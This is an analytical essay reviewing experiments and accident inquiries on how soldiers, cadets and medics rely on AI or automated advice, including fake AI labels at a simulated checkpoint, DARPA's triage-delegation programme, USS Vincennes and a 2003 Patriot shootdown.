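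Shereshevsky also reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. The comparison shows that participants did not favour the machine over a person, but it does not show whether they relied on the machine more than was warranted. Suppose only half of all recommended targets are sound, and officers approve 80% of the analysts' recommendations and 70% of the software's. The officers would trust the software less than the analysts but still approve too many of its strikes.

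The finding of algorithm aversion has a similar weakness. Approving fewer strikes when software recommends them than when analysts do is a mistake only if the software's recommendations are at least as sound. An officer with good reason to think they are less sound should approve fewer of them, and the gap in approvals should grow with the collateral damage even if he has no dislike of algorithms.

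Suppose an officer counts destroying a genuine target as a gain of 10 units and striking the wrong one as a loss of 10. If he also expects 2 units of harm to bystanders in either case, the strike is worth approving when the target is more than 60% likely to be genuine. If he expects 8 units, the threshold rises to 90%. Suppose he also believes that analysts are right 92% of the time and the software 85% of the time. He will then approve recommendations from both when he expects 2 units of harm to bystanders, but only the analysts' when he expects 8. Whether he is making a mistake depends on whether 92% and 85% are the true rates, which cannot be determined from approval figures.

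The reviewers' own characteristics also seem to have affected their decisions. According to a reader who summarised the paper's results in a comment under Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this second-hand summary is accurate, approval depended partly on traits of the reviewer that have no bearing on whether the target is genuine.

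A lower approval rate does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers who approved 80% of the targets from the human-led process would authorise 80 strikes, while approving only 40% of the system's targets would result in 7,300. Officers who are sceptical in a survey may also make hurried decisions in a war. Reports from Gaza, which War on the Rocks describes as politically contested, suggest that operators spent little time reviewing strikes proposed by an AI system.

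### What the source data changed

The researchers also tested the effect of showing participants some of the information behind a recommendation. According to the same reader's comment, they did this in the second experiment, where each scenario came with three points of source data. The preference for human analysts shrank. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, describes the effect as a reduction in aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap".

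Both descriptions can be accurate if the remaining gap was too small to detect. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half judging each source, and each person made one decision. A measured gap of zero would then be compatible with a true gap of about 6 percentage points in either direction, so "reduced" is the safer word. If the source data appeared only in the second experiment, the comparison is also between two groups of people, who may have differed in other ways.

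A plausible reason for the effect is that an officer who receives only a verdict has little to judge it by except the reputation of its source. Once he can see the evidence, such as a photograph of a rocket launcher in a courtyard, he can form his own view, and it should matter less whether an analyst or an algorithm picked it out.

A smaller gap in approval rates doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. It could come from approving more of the software's strikes or fewer of the analysts', and either change could be for the worse. According to the abstract, the added features also led to more thoughtful evaluations, but equal approval rates are not enough to support that claim.

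Source data also reveal less about a system than they may seem to. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) cites research in which "explainable" models remained as opaque in practice as models without explanations. An officer may see three facts about a target without learning how the system weighed them, or why it chose this man over his neighbour. The three facts may be a call, a location and a list of contacts, all from one telephone. They would then agree even if the wrong person was carrying it, which is the kind of redundant evidence Kahneman and Klein warn about. Another reader of Schneier's post, who says he has worked with intelligence analysts, objects that somebody who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has withheld others.

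A more demanding test would deliberately include faulty recommendations. Some participants would see source data that supported the strike, and others would see data that undermined it. If the display helps people judge strikes, they should approve more of the sound ones and fewer of the unsound ones. If approvals rise for both, the display is persuading people to approve strikes regardless of the data.

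### Shooting or holding fire at a checkpoint

The Australian experiment comes closer than any other to the gunner's problem. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes sessions in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees aimed a remote weapon with a mouse and clicked to fire.

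Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, drawn from 24 that the researchers had made. In six of the 12, somebody in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin, approached a colleague and took out either a rifle or a camera. In the other six, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Of the 24 clips, eight had correct labels, eight had wrong ones and eight had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that draws a box around an object and names it, but no software was identifying objects in the clips.

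The briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so participants could not identify an enemy by a weapon alone. Their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent before opening fire. They also saw the Red Card, the Australian Army's pocket summary of the conditions for shooting. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot a person who produced a rifle or gun and to hold fire on a person with a camera or phone.

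The labels had no detectable effect on the first 54 participants, who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips and recruited another 27 people.

| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, 54 people | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage, 27 people | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

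The paper presents these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but their averages match the overall rates for all the clips, 77.6% and 69.4%. With blurred footage, people did best when the labels were wrong. If the 324 decisions in that round were divided evenly among the three columns, the percentages represent 75, 72 and 78 correct decisions out of 108, so the results differ by only six decisions at most.

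The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a clip changes the odds of a correct decision when the other features stay the same. An estimate of zero means no effect, and an estimate generally has to be about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to count as statistically significant. In the clear cabin clips, the estimate for replacing the rifle with a camera is −1.72, with a standard error of 0.18, which means dividing the odds of a correct decision by about 31. None of the model's eight estimates for labels, which cover both kinds of clip and both rounds, is as much as twice its standard error.

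### The man with the camera

One case in the cabin clips is a person in military clothing, filmed clearly, with a wrong label. The model's estimated chance of a correct decision is 94% if he produces a rifle but only 32% if he produces a camera, so about two-thirds of the participants would shoot a man holding a camera. Based on the same estimates, the 32% rises only to 35% with a correct label. In blurred footage, the chance of a correct decision about the camera is about 20% with a wrong label and 16% with a correct one.

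For labels, the published table of probabilities differs slightly from the model's estimates. In blurred footage of a man with a rifle, for example, the table shows a correct label raising the chance of a correct decision from 87% to 90%, whereas the estimates imply a fall to 84%. The table seems to have been calculated by changing only one of the model's two label terms and leaving the other set to "wrong label". Neither difference is statistically significant, so the conclusion is the same either way.

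Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the camera's unusual shape. They had chosen it because people and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in the field. A correct label could have been useful for such an object.

Elsewhere they interpret the results as a tendency to hesitate before firing. They report that, with clear footage, participants were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures cannot be correct if most people shot the man with the camera. They make sense if they mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, about 3 in 10 shots hit an unarmed person with clear footage, and nearly 4 in 10 did with blurred footage. These participants fired too readily, at least at the man with the camera.

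After each clip, participants said whether they felt they had made the right decision, and most felt they had, even when they were wrong. Confidence was higher with blurred footage than with clear footage, although accuracy was lower. This may be partly because the two rounds had different participants. A third of the second group had experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11% of the first.

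### Labels that deserved to be ignored

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, use the same experiment to question the assumption that soldiers will pay attention to the software. Both optimists and pessimists about decision-support systems assume this. Optimists expect the systems to prevent mistakes, while pessimists fear over-reliance and moral deskilling, the loss of ethical skill through lack of practice.

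These soldiers had good reason to ignore the labels. Half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, which made them no more useful than a coin toss, and the briefing had warned that labels could be incorrect. Participants could also catch the errors, because they had about 20 seconds to compare each label with the picture. Many said they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed a mistake. Ignoring such labels is calibrated reliance, but it is weak evidence of how the same people would treat labels that were usually right.

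One mistake is weak evidence against a system, though. For a future experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest a system that is right 80% of the time. Such a system would have about an 83% chance of making at least one error in eight labels. A crew that stopped using it after the first error would usually lose a useful aid within the first dozen figures.

Dobos and colleagues doubt that the warning is the whole explanation. They suggest that people trust their own senses out of lifelong habit, and may prefer them even to a tool they believe is accurate. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this habit from that of the warning, because every participant received the warning. To separate them, half the participants would have to do the task without it.

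These results also don't show that labels have no effect. A rough calculation that treats each decision as independent puts the true advantage of correct over wrong labels between −5 and +11 percentage points for the clear footage, and between −15 and +9 for the blurred footage. Many commanders would want a system that prevented 1 mistake in 10, and this experiment could easily have missed a benefit of that size. It could also have missed harm from wrong labels, if that harm was as rare as among the West Point cadets. An earlier pilot study by the same team did suggest that labels had some influence.

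The model is also limited by its assumption that a label changes the odds by the same factor whatever the person is holding. If a label helped only with the camera, which was hard to identify, that effect would be hard to detect among all the rifles that people recognised without help.

Participants reported that the labels had some influence on them, and more when the footage was blurred. With clear footage, 29.1% said a correct label had affected their decision positively, and 34.2% said a wrong one had affected it negatively. With blurred footage, the shares were 37.7% and 45.2%. But about a quarter of answers in the blurred round described a correct label as a negative influence, probably because it contradicted what the participant thought he saw. People seem to have judged the labels by whether they agreed with them. An unsettling label may also have delayed the shot without changing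 the decision, but the model covers only whether the decision was correct.

### When people fall back on their own senses

The Israeli and Australian results are compatible with the idea that people give less weight to an adviser when they can examine the evidence themselves. The Australians could watch the figure for the whole clip, and the labels made no measurable difference. The Israelis had to rely on somebody else's account of a target, and it mattered to them whether the account came from a person or a machine, though less once they could see source data. The simulated drone missions also fit this explanation, since participants had to answer from memory and usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

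This is still a hypothesis. Blurring the clips should have made the labels more influential, and participants said it did, but their decisions do not show it. The experiments also differ in task, participants and what the researchers said about the adviser. A direct test would give the same soldiers advice of known accuracy and vary only how well they could see.

Combat could make people rely on the AI more or less than they did in these experiments. Neither experiment put participants in danger or deprived them of sleep, and several Australians complained that the clips were slow and lacked urgency. A gunner with eight seconds to decide may follow more wrong labels because he has less time to catch them, or fear might make him shoot before he reads the label. The length of the task also matters, because people learn to ignore labels over twelve clips with frequent mistakes but may stop watching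 the road after a month of correct ones.

The trainees said they focused on body language and movement, which they thought an automated system would struggle to interpret. They were right to disregard random labels, but their own reading of the scene led most of them to shoot a man for holding an odd-looking camera. They felt confident whether they were right or wrong, so a gunner who checks the label or asks the comrade on the roof only when he feels unsure would miss some of his mistakes.

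## Experiments on moral advice and delegated triage

The Australian trainees who shot the man with the camera made a mistake that anyone could confirm by walking up to him. Some military decisions can't be checked this way. Suppose somebody attacks the checkpoint, and a medic who can treat only one person at a time finds the gunner and the attacker with equally serious wounds. Two experienced medics could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whom to treat first.

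DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has built a programme around cases like this. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. Testers normally count how often software gives the right answer, which requires people to agree on that answer. Without agreement, testers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate for advice such as "treat the gunner first", and a medic has no accuracy figure to help decide how much to rely on the software.

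The decision still depends on accurate predictions, such as which man will bleed to death sooner. Some answers are also unacceptable even when people disagree. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which medics treat the wounded, whichever side they fought on. Treating the gunner first because he is a comrade breaks that rule if the attacker's need is more urgent. Medics may choose between them only when their needs are equally urgent.

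### The same dilemma with a human or a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, as part of a course, the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human assistant and 41 to a humanoid robot.

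Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would mean about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers would mean about 4 million. The other three options were compromises. The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then gave written advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadets chose a third time.

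After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. These were 10 of the 21 advised by a human and 20 of the 41 advised by a robot. Almost all the changes went in the recommended direction, so they were probably not random second thoughts. However, no group answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how much people change their answers on their own.

The evidence supports the claim that a robot's moral advice can sway many cadets, but not Tossell and colleagues' stronger conclusion that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people can. The two shares are almost identical, but the groups were small, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's. The researchers planned an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, but their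 paper reports no result.

When the assistant reversed its advice, 28 of the 30 changed again. Everyone who changed at this stage chose fewer civilian deaths. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people who gave way to advice reassert their own values. But the cadets were also doing what the assistant had just recommended. They all received the two recommendations in the same order, so the experiment cannot distinguish a return to their own values from following the latest advice. Reversing the order for half the cadets would have distinguished the two explanations.

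Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers at first, 14 finished with a different answer from their original one. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had integrated the advice into their own views. But among all 62 cadets, 19 ended up more protective of civilians than they had started and only one ended up less so. At least 13 of the 14 had therefore moved past their starting point in the direction of the second recommendation, and hardly anyone retained any effect of the first.

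### Why the cadets discounted their advisers

Some cadets doubted that the robot could advise on moral questions. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another found it useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice. No cadet with a human adviser doubted that the adviser could reason morally. Those who objected criticised the advice or the man himself, and one called him an idiot. One cadet could not remember who the adviser was, despite the three-month course. Another changed his answer because he trusted the adviser.

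The cadet who would accept intelligence but not advice from the robot was making a reasonable distinction. Tossell and colleagues distinguish moral trust, a willingness to endorse an adviser's values, from epistemic trust, reliance on an adviser's better perception, experience or reasoning.

After the first recommendation, only 8 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 3 of the 21 advised by a human mentioned trust or distrust. Many more discussed the deaths. Some pointed to the lower death toll, while others argued that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. One chose the second-lowest death toll because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

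The options already showed the approximate number of deaths, so the first recommendation added no new facts. A cadet who then gave more weight to the number of deaths was responding to a reason he could assess for himself, so he needed little trust in the adviser. This may be why human and robot advisers had such similar effects. The gunner can't assess the label "armed" for himself when the screen is too dim to show what the man is carrying.

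### How In the Moment matches an AI to a medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme goes beyond advice to study when people will delegate the decision. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, published by Kitware, which develops AI for the programme, describes the second phase, begun in April 2025, as working towards delegation with the human "off the loop". Nobody would then oversee each decision as the system makes it, which leaves open who would answer for a bad one.

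The programme borrowed its method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so developers compare the software's outline with the spread of outlines that experts drew. If the software's outline consistently falls within that spread, they consider the software comparable to a person. DARPA proposed judging decisions the same way. Falling within the spread shows only that some trusted experts would have made a similar choice. If most of the experts favour their own side's wounded, a system that does the same can still pass.

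In the study with military medical staff, the procedure had four steps:

1. The medic answers triage scenarios designed to measure four attributes. *Merit focus* is how far a patient's blame for the situation affects priority. *Affiliation focus* is how far the medic favours patients from the same unit. The other two are the weight the medic gives to personal safety, and the tendency to search for more casualties instead of staying with those already found.
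2. Developers set an AI to the medic's profile. As Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's version, a large language model scores each option against the attributes, and a statistical model uses the scores to produce a recommendation.
3. The medic reviews decisions by the matched AI, by a baseline AI with no profile and by an AI set to a very different profile.
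4. The medic rates how far to trust each one and chooses which to delegate to.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of the second step. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, and the thief is in worse condition. The baseline system puts the thief first because of his injuries. After developers instruct it to give weight to moral desert, it puts the other person first, citing that patient's greater "moral merit".

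### Trust ratings and forced choices

For *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. They report results for 64 of them.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to AIs whose decisions were closer to their own, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers deliberately included AIs that were very unlike the participant, which should make a link easier to detect. The link could be weaker among systems that differ less.

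Participants showed a much clearer preference for the matched AI when they had to choose between it and the baseline, picking it 85% of the time. Both results can be true because trust ratings vary partly with how generous each medic is, with some scoring every machine low and others scoring them all high. A forced choice removes this variation because each medic compares the two systems directly, so even a slight preference determines the choice.

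The 85% therefore shows which AI the participants preferred, but not how strongly they preferred it or whether they wanted to delegate to either. According to Kitware, DARPA aims to raise the proportion of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. If that measure counts choices between two AIs, the programme could reach its goal while medics would still rather make every decision themselves.

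The link between agreeing with an AI and trusting it is similarly weak among people with no medical training. In a pilot for the programme, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), Smith, Bedoya and colleagues recruited 263 civilians online. Each made four triage choices and then rated AIs that had made the same or the opposite choice in similar cases. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 in one group and 0.15 in the other. If civilians and combat medics respond to similarity in much the same way, the response probably has little to do with professional insight into good triage. Holbrook and colleagues found a similar response in their drone experiments, in which people became more confident when a robot agreed with them at random.

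The pilot also varied whether the AI explained its choice. Some participants saw an explanation, some could open one with a button and some had none. Those without explanations tended to report less trust, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated loss of trust without an explanation was larger when the AI disagreed with the participant, which contradicts Smith and colleagues' suggestion that explanations helped most when the AI agreed. That pattern was not significant either, so the pilot gives little guidance on whether explanations would help a medic accept a decision he disliked.

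McVay and colleagues report that attribute scores based on questions about hypothetical patients predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which participants treated casualties and whom they evacuated. The system may therefore match medics' real habits as well as their questionnaire answers. This makes the matching more credible but also makes bad habits more likely to carry over.

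### Comparisons with a human colleague

Medics may prefer one AI to another but still prefer a human medic to both. To test this, DARPA's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a control. Other professionals would review each set of decisions without knowing whether it came from a matched AI, a baseline AI or a person, and then say which they would delegate to. The results from the 64 participants compare one AI with another, so they cannot show whether participants would prefer either to a human colleague.

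Civilian research gives some reason to expect people to prefer human judgement to AI. *Who is more trustworthy?*, a study of medical triage, found that users trusted a human doctor more than an AI doctor, although the gap was smaller when the AI was more humanlike.

In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) varied the collaborator's goals and whether it was described as a person or an automated system. The 132 participants, mostly from a large American university, imagined running a clinic that could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to maximise the total while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. After making their own selection, they could replace it with the collaborator's. The researcher had in fact written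 all the recommendations in advance.

None of the 66 people with a misaligned collaborator delegated to it. Among the 66 with an aligned one, 24 delegated to the human and 15 to the automation. The misaligned recommendations also broke the points rule and would have made the clinic lose patients, so participants may have rejected them for scoring badly rather than for reflecting different goals. This weakens the first result as evidence that shared goals affect delegation.

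Lee reports no statistically significant difference between the number of people who delegated to the aligned human (24) and to the aligned automation (15). However, the test compared only these counts and left out the people who declined. If there were 33 people in each group, 73% accepted the human's selection and 45% the automation's. If there were no real difference between the groups, a standard test of those shares would put the probability of a gap at least this large at about 2 to 5%, depending on the method. This suggests that, even with shared goals, people were more willing to delegate to a person.

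Some participants thought the human had more expertise, but others had reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision: they wanted to spare the collaborator's feelings or help the collaborator's career. Many also expected that they could discuss the reasoning with a human. In a real aid post, asking "why him first?" could reveal a mistake.

### The British trials

In October 2025, Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, used DARPA's methods in trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, lists the attributes as merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life that a patient could expect. The researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in simulated mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. They used AI to imitate a lead medic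 whose priorities did or did not match the participant's. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to him. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

Concealing the AI prevents participants who dislike machines from marking the decisions down for that reason, so the trial can measure the effect of similar priorities separately. But a medic who believes that a colleague made the decisions may also assume that the colleague has years of training, would notice something odd and would have to explain the decisions afterwards. The medic may no longer be willing to delegate after learning that an AI made them. Telling half the participants that the same decisions came from an AI would show how much of that willingness remains.

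Dstl said that analysis of the trials would inform its further research. As of early October 2026, no results appear to have been published.

### Similar values and trustworthiness

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) presents a score for the similarity between a human and an AI as a way to establish appropriate trust. DARPA (2024) says it wants AI that people are willing to trust without being foolish to do so. The experiments measure whether people are willing to trust the AI, but determining whether that trust would be foolish requires a separate argument.

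A medic can reasonably prefer a deputy who shares their priorities. When facts alone cannot settle a choice, the medic needs some other basis for selecting a deputy, and one with the same priorities is predictable because they will usually do what the medic would have done. When casualties arrive faster than one person can assess them, the medic can also hand over some patients without giving up the principles behind the decisions. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that acceptable principles are a ground for trust.

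But acceptable principles need not be identical to one's own, and one's own may be bad. A medic who favours soldiers from his unit will get a matched system that favours them too, and the method counts this as success. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes the programme's triage dataset, in which a lack of fairness can mean favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. The scenarios label choices as high or low on an attribute, and the AI is correct when it picks the one that fits its target, so an AI set to low fairness is correct when it makes the unfair choice.

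The similarity score also depends on which user the system is compared with. Suppose one medic always puts his own unit first and another never considers a patient's unit. The same AI could score high with the first and low with the second while making identical decisions. The score therefore cannot establish whether trust is appropriate, because the same system would then be both trustworthy and untrustworthy.

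Most of the risk falls on the casualty, who may belong to another unit or to the enemy, so the medic's approval is no evidence that the casualty would have reason to accept the rule. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, written for a project on battlefield triage, therefore has designers consider casualties, commanders and affected civilians as well as the medics who would operate the drone.

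A system that shares a medic's values can be a worse choice, even by the medic's own standards, than a more accurate system that does not. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation must weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Suppose a medic must set priorities in 100 pairs of casualties. In 90 pairs the injuries settle who should go first, and in the other 10 only values do. A system that shares the medic's values and reads injuries correctly 70% of the time makes the choice the medic would want in 63 of the 90 pairs and all of the other 10, for a total of 73. A system with different values that reads injuries correctly 90% of the time makes the choice the medic would want in 81 pairs, even if it disagrees with the medic in all 10 pairs that depend on values. The triage scenarios in these experiments state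 the patients' injuries, so they would not reveal this difference in accuracy.

A system designed to agree with the medic is also of little use as a second opinion. If the medic has overlooked a patient because of the patient's uniform, an AI with matched priorities is likely to repeat the mistake. An adviser with different priorities could at least make the medic defend the choice.

### Setting the commander's priorities instead

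The objection about partiality applies to copying whatever values a medic has. Developers could instead set the AI to priorities that a commander has chosen openly, after consulting doctors and lawyers. For example, the policy could ignore a patient's unit and any blame for the attack, put the most urgent injuries first and specify when a medic should leave one patient to search for others. The technology does not appear to need a real person as its model, since McVay and colleagues report that their AI also matched invented profiles combining two attributes better than the baseline did.

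Medics and lawyers could read such a policy and challenge it before anyone was wounded, and casualties would face the same rule whichever medic reached them. But a commander can be partial too, and might put the lightly wounded ahead of the dying to get soldiers back in the fight. Software would apply that preference at every aid post, where individual medics might have resisted it. The commander's intent also changes with the situation, as DARPA recognises, so somebody would have to revise the settings and make sure medics knew.

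Medics whose own priorities differ from the policy might trust the system less. The correlation of 0.22 suggests that the loss of trust would be modest on average, although the 85% figure suggests that many medics would choose a system with priorities closer to their own. A commander could reduce the problem by explaining the policy and letting medics override it in cases it does not cover.

A written policy would also restore a standard for testing. Doctors could apply it to a set of cases in advance, and testers could then count how often the AI, the medic and a human colleague departed from the policy. A medic could then judge the AI by how reliably it followed the rules instead of by how closely it resembled him, although the test would not prove that the policy was right.

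## Three accidents involving displays, crews and comrades

None of the experiments put anyone in danger, but accident inquiries show how crews used advice in real operations. Where recordings survive, investigators can compare what people believed with what their equipment displayed. In three cases between 1988 and 2003, American forces shot down civilian or friendly aircraft after nobody corrected a false identification.

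### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments by two officers senior to him. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system, which had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses.

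| Time (GMT) | What the tapes show | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft appears over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | It climbs through about 6,000 feet | He reports a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and an operator tags the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen |
| 06:51 | It climbs through 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer suggests it may be an airliner |
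| 06:52 | It reaches 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | It passes 11,000 feet at 15 miles | The tactical information coordinator starts to report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | It is above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | It is at 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time fighting the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to keep the other on target threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room.

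The "F-14" label came from a real signal that the supervisor matched to the wrong aircraft. Military and civilian aircraft answer electronic queries with coded replies, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, but the area his equipment queried did not move with it, so he was still querying the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Once an operator typed "F-14" on the large screen, anyone who looked up saw the crew's own conclusion on a computer display.

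The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which seemed to confirm the threat. But Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and according to the fleet's briefing, airliners would not answer on the military one. An attacker would presumably have kept quiet too. If airliners and attackers both usually stay silent, silence hardly changes the odds that an aircraft is hostile.

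Recent experience could also have misled the crew. In the month before, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those figures cover only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Flight 655 was on the timetable, though it left 27 minutes late.

### The false report of a descent

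The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. The coordinator's own console showed the altitude rising, but he reported that it was falling. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or passed on ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The inquiry could not establish which explanation was right.

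The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same altitude reading on his console. He passed on the report without checking it, and later said that he had worked with these people and "had no reason to doubt them". Trust in comrades usually saves time, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments that nobody can double-check every report in battle. But the officer could have checked this one by glancing at his console.

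Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached it independently. Their memories were unreliable as well. One recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet, a figure Fogarty traced to its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Several remembered the same wrong IFF code, 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty blamed imperfect recall, but the identical error suggests they had also picked up the number from one another.

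The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft climbing, and some of them judged it to be an airliner. The officer directing the frigate's weapons did not recall hearing this, and it did not reach Rogers.

### What Aegis identified

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending, but the inquiry supports only "ascending". Aegis recorded a climb and an IFF reply of a type that both civilian and military aircraft can send. The ship's radar operators could not determine the aircraft's size. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Under standing orders, crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Investigators later combined the tapes with intelligence and information from the Sides, and found that Flight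 655 had flown like a normal airliner.

Aegis did not display "civilian", so the crew did not reject correct advice from a machine. The coordinator misreported the altitude, and the officer who relied on him did not look at the displayed figure. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as an example of harmful bias against automation, which they link to the navy's preference for human decisions, but Fogarty's findings describe nobody who doubted the altitude because a computer had supplied it.

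### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the Patriot cases, the software itself made the false identification. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

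The Patriot displayed a symbol for such a missile heading towards the battery. The operators sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Several separate faults contributed:

- **Software:** The criteria for classing an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Register (2004) quotes the British minister's phrase, "wide classification criteria".
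- **The Tornado's equipment:** Its IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had seemed to the crew to be working normally.
- **Communications:** The battery was operating on its own, without its full communications equipment, so its operators knew less about other aircraft in the area.
- **Procedure:** The rules of engagement and the firing doctrine favoured an early shot in self-defence.
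- **Training:** The operators had practised against general threats more than they had practised recognising false alarms.

The two governments emphasised different faults. Caplin (2004), the minister's statement to Parliament, lists the battery's misidentification as the immediate cause and the failed IFF as one of several contributing factors. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the IFF failure. Both accounts can be true, since a working IFF would probably have prevented the shot and narrower criteria might have too.

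It is less clear whether the operators showed automation bias. An official American review in 2005, summarised by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, criticised the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Researchers they cite describe operators who had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses a narrower test. A person shows weak automation bias by failing to consult accessible evidence against the system's advice, and strong bias by following the advice despite knowing of such evidence. An error caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as bias.

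The Tornado case is doubtful by that test, because the IFF query seemed to support the classification and the operators had few other sources of information. They could still have relied on the Patriot more than its accuracy warranted, if they had reason to know it often raised false alarms. Jovchevski and colleagues say investigations found that operators followed its classifications despite noticing errors on some displays. Such errors give operators reason to be cautious about every track, but do not show which track is wrong.

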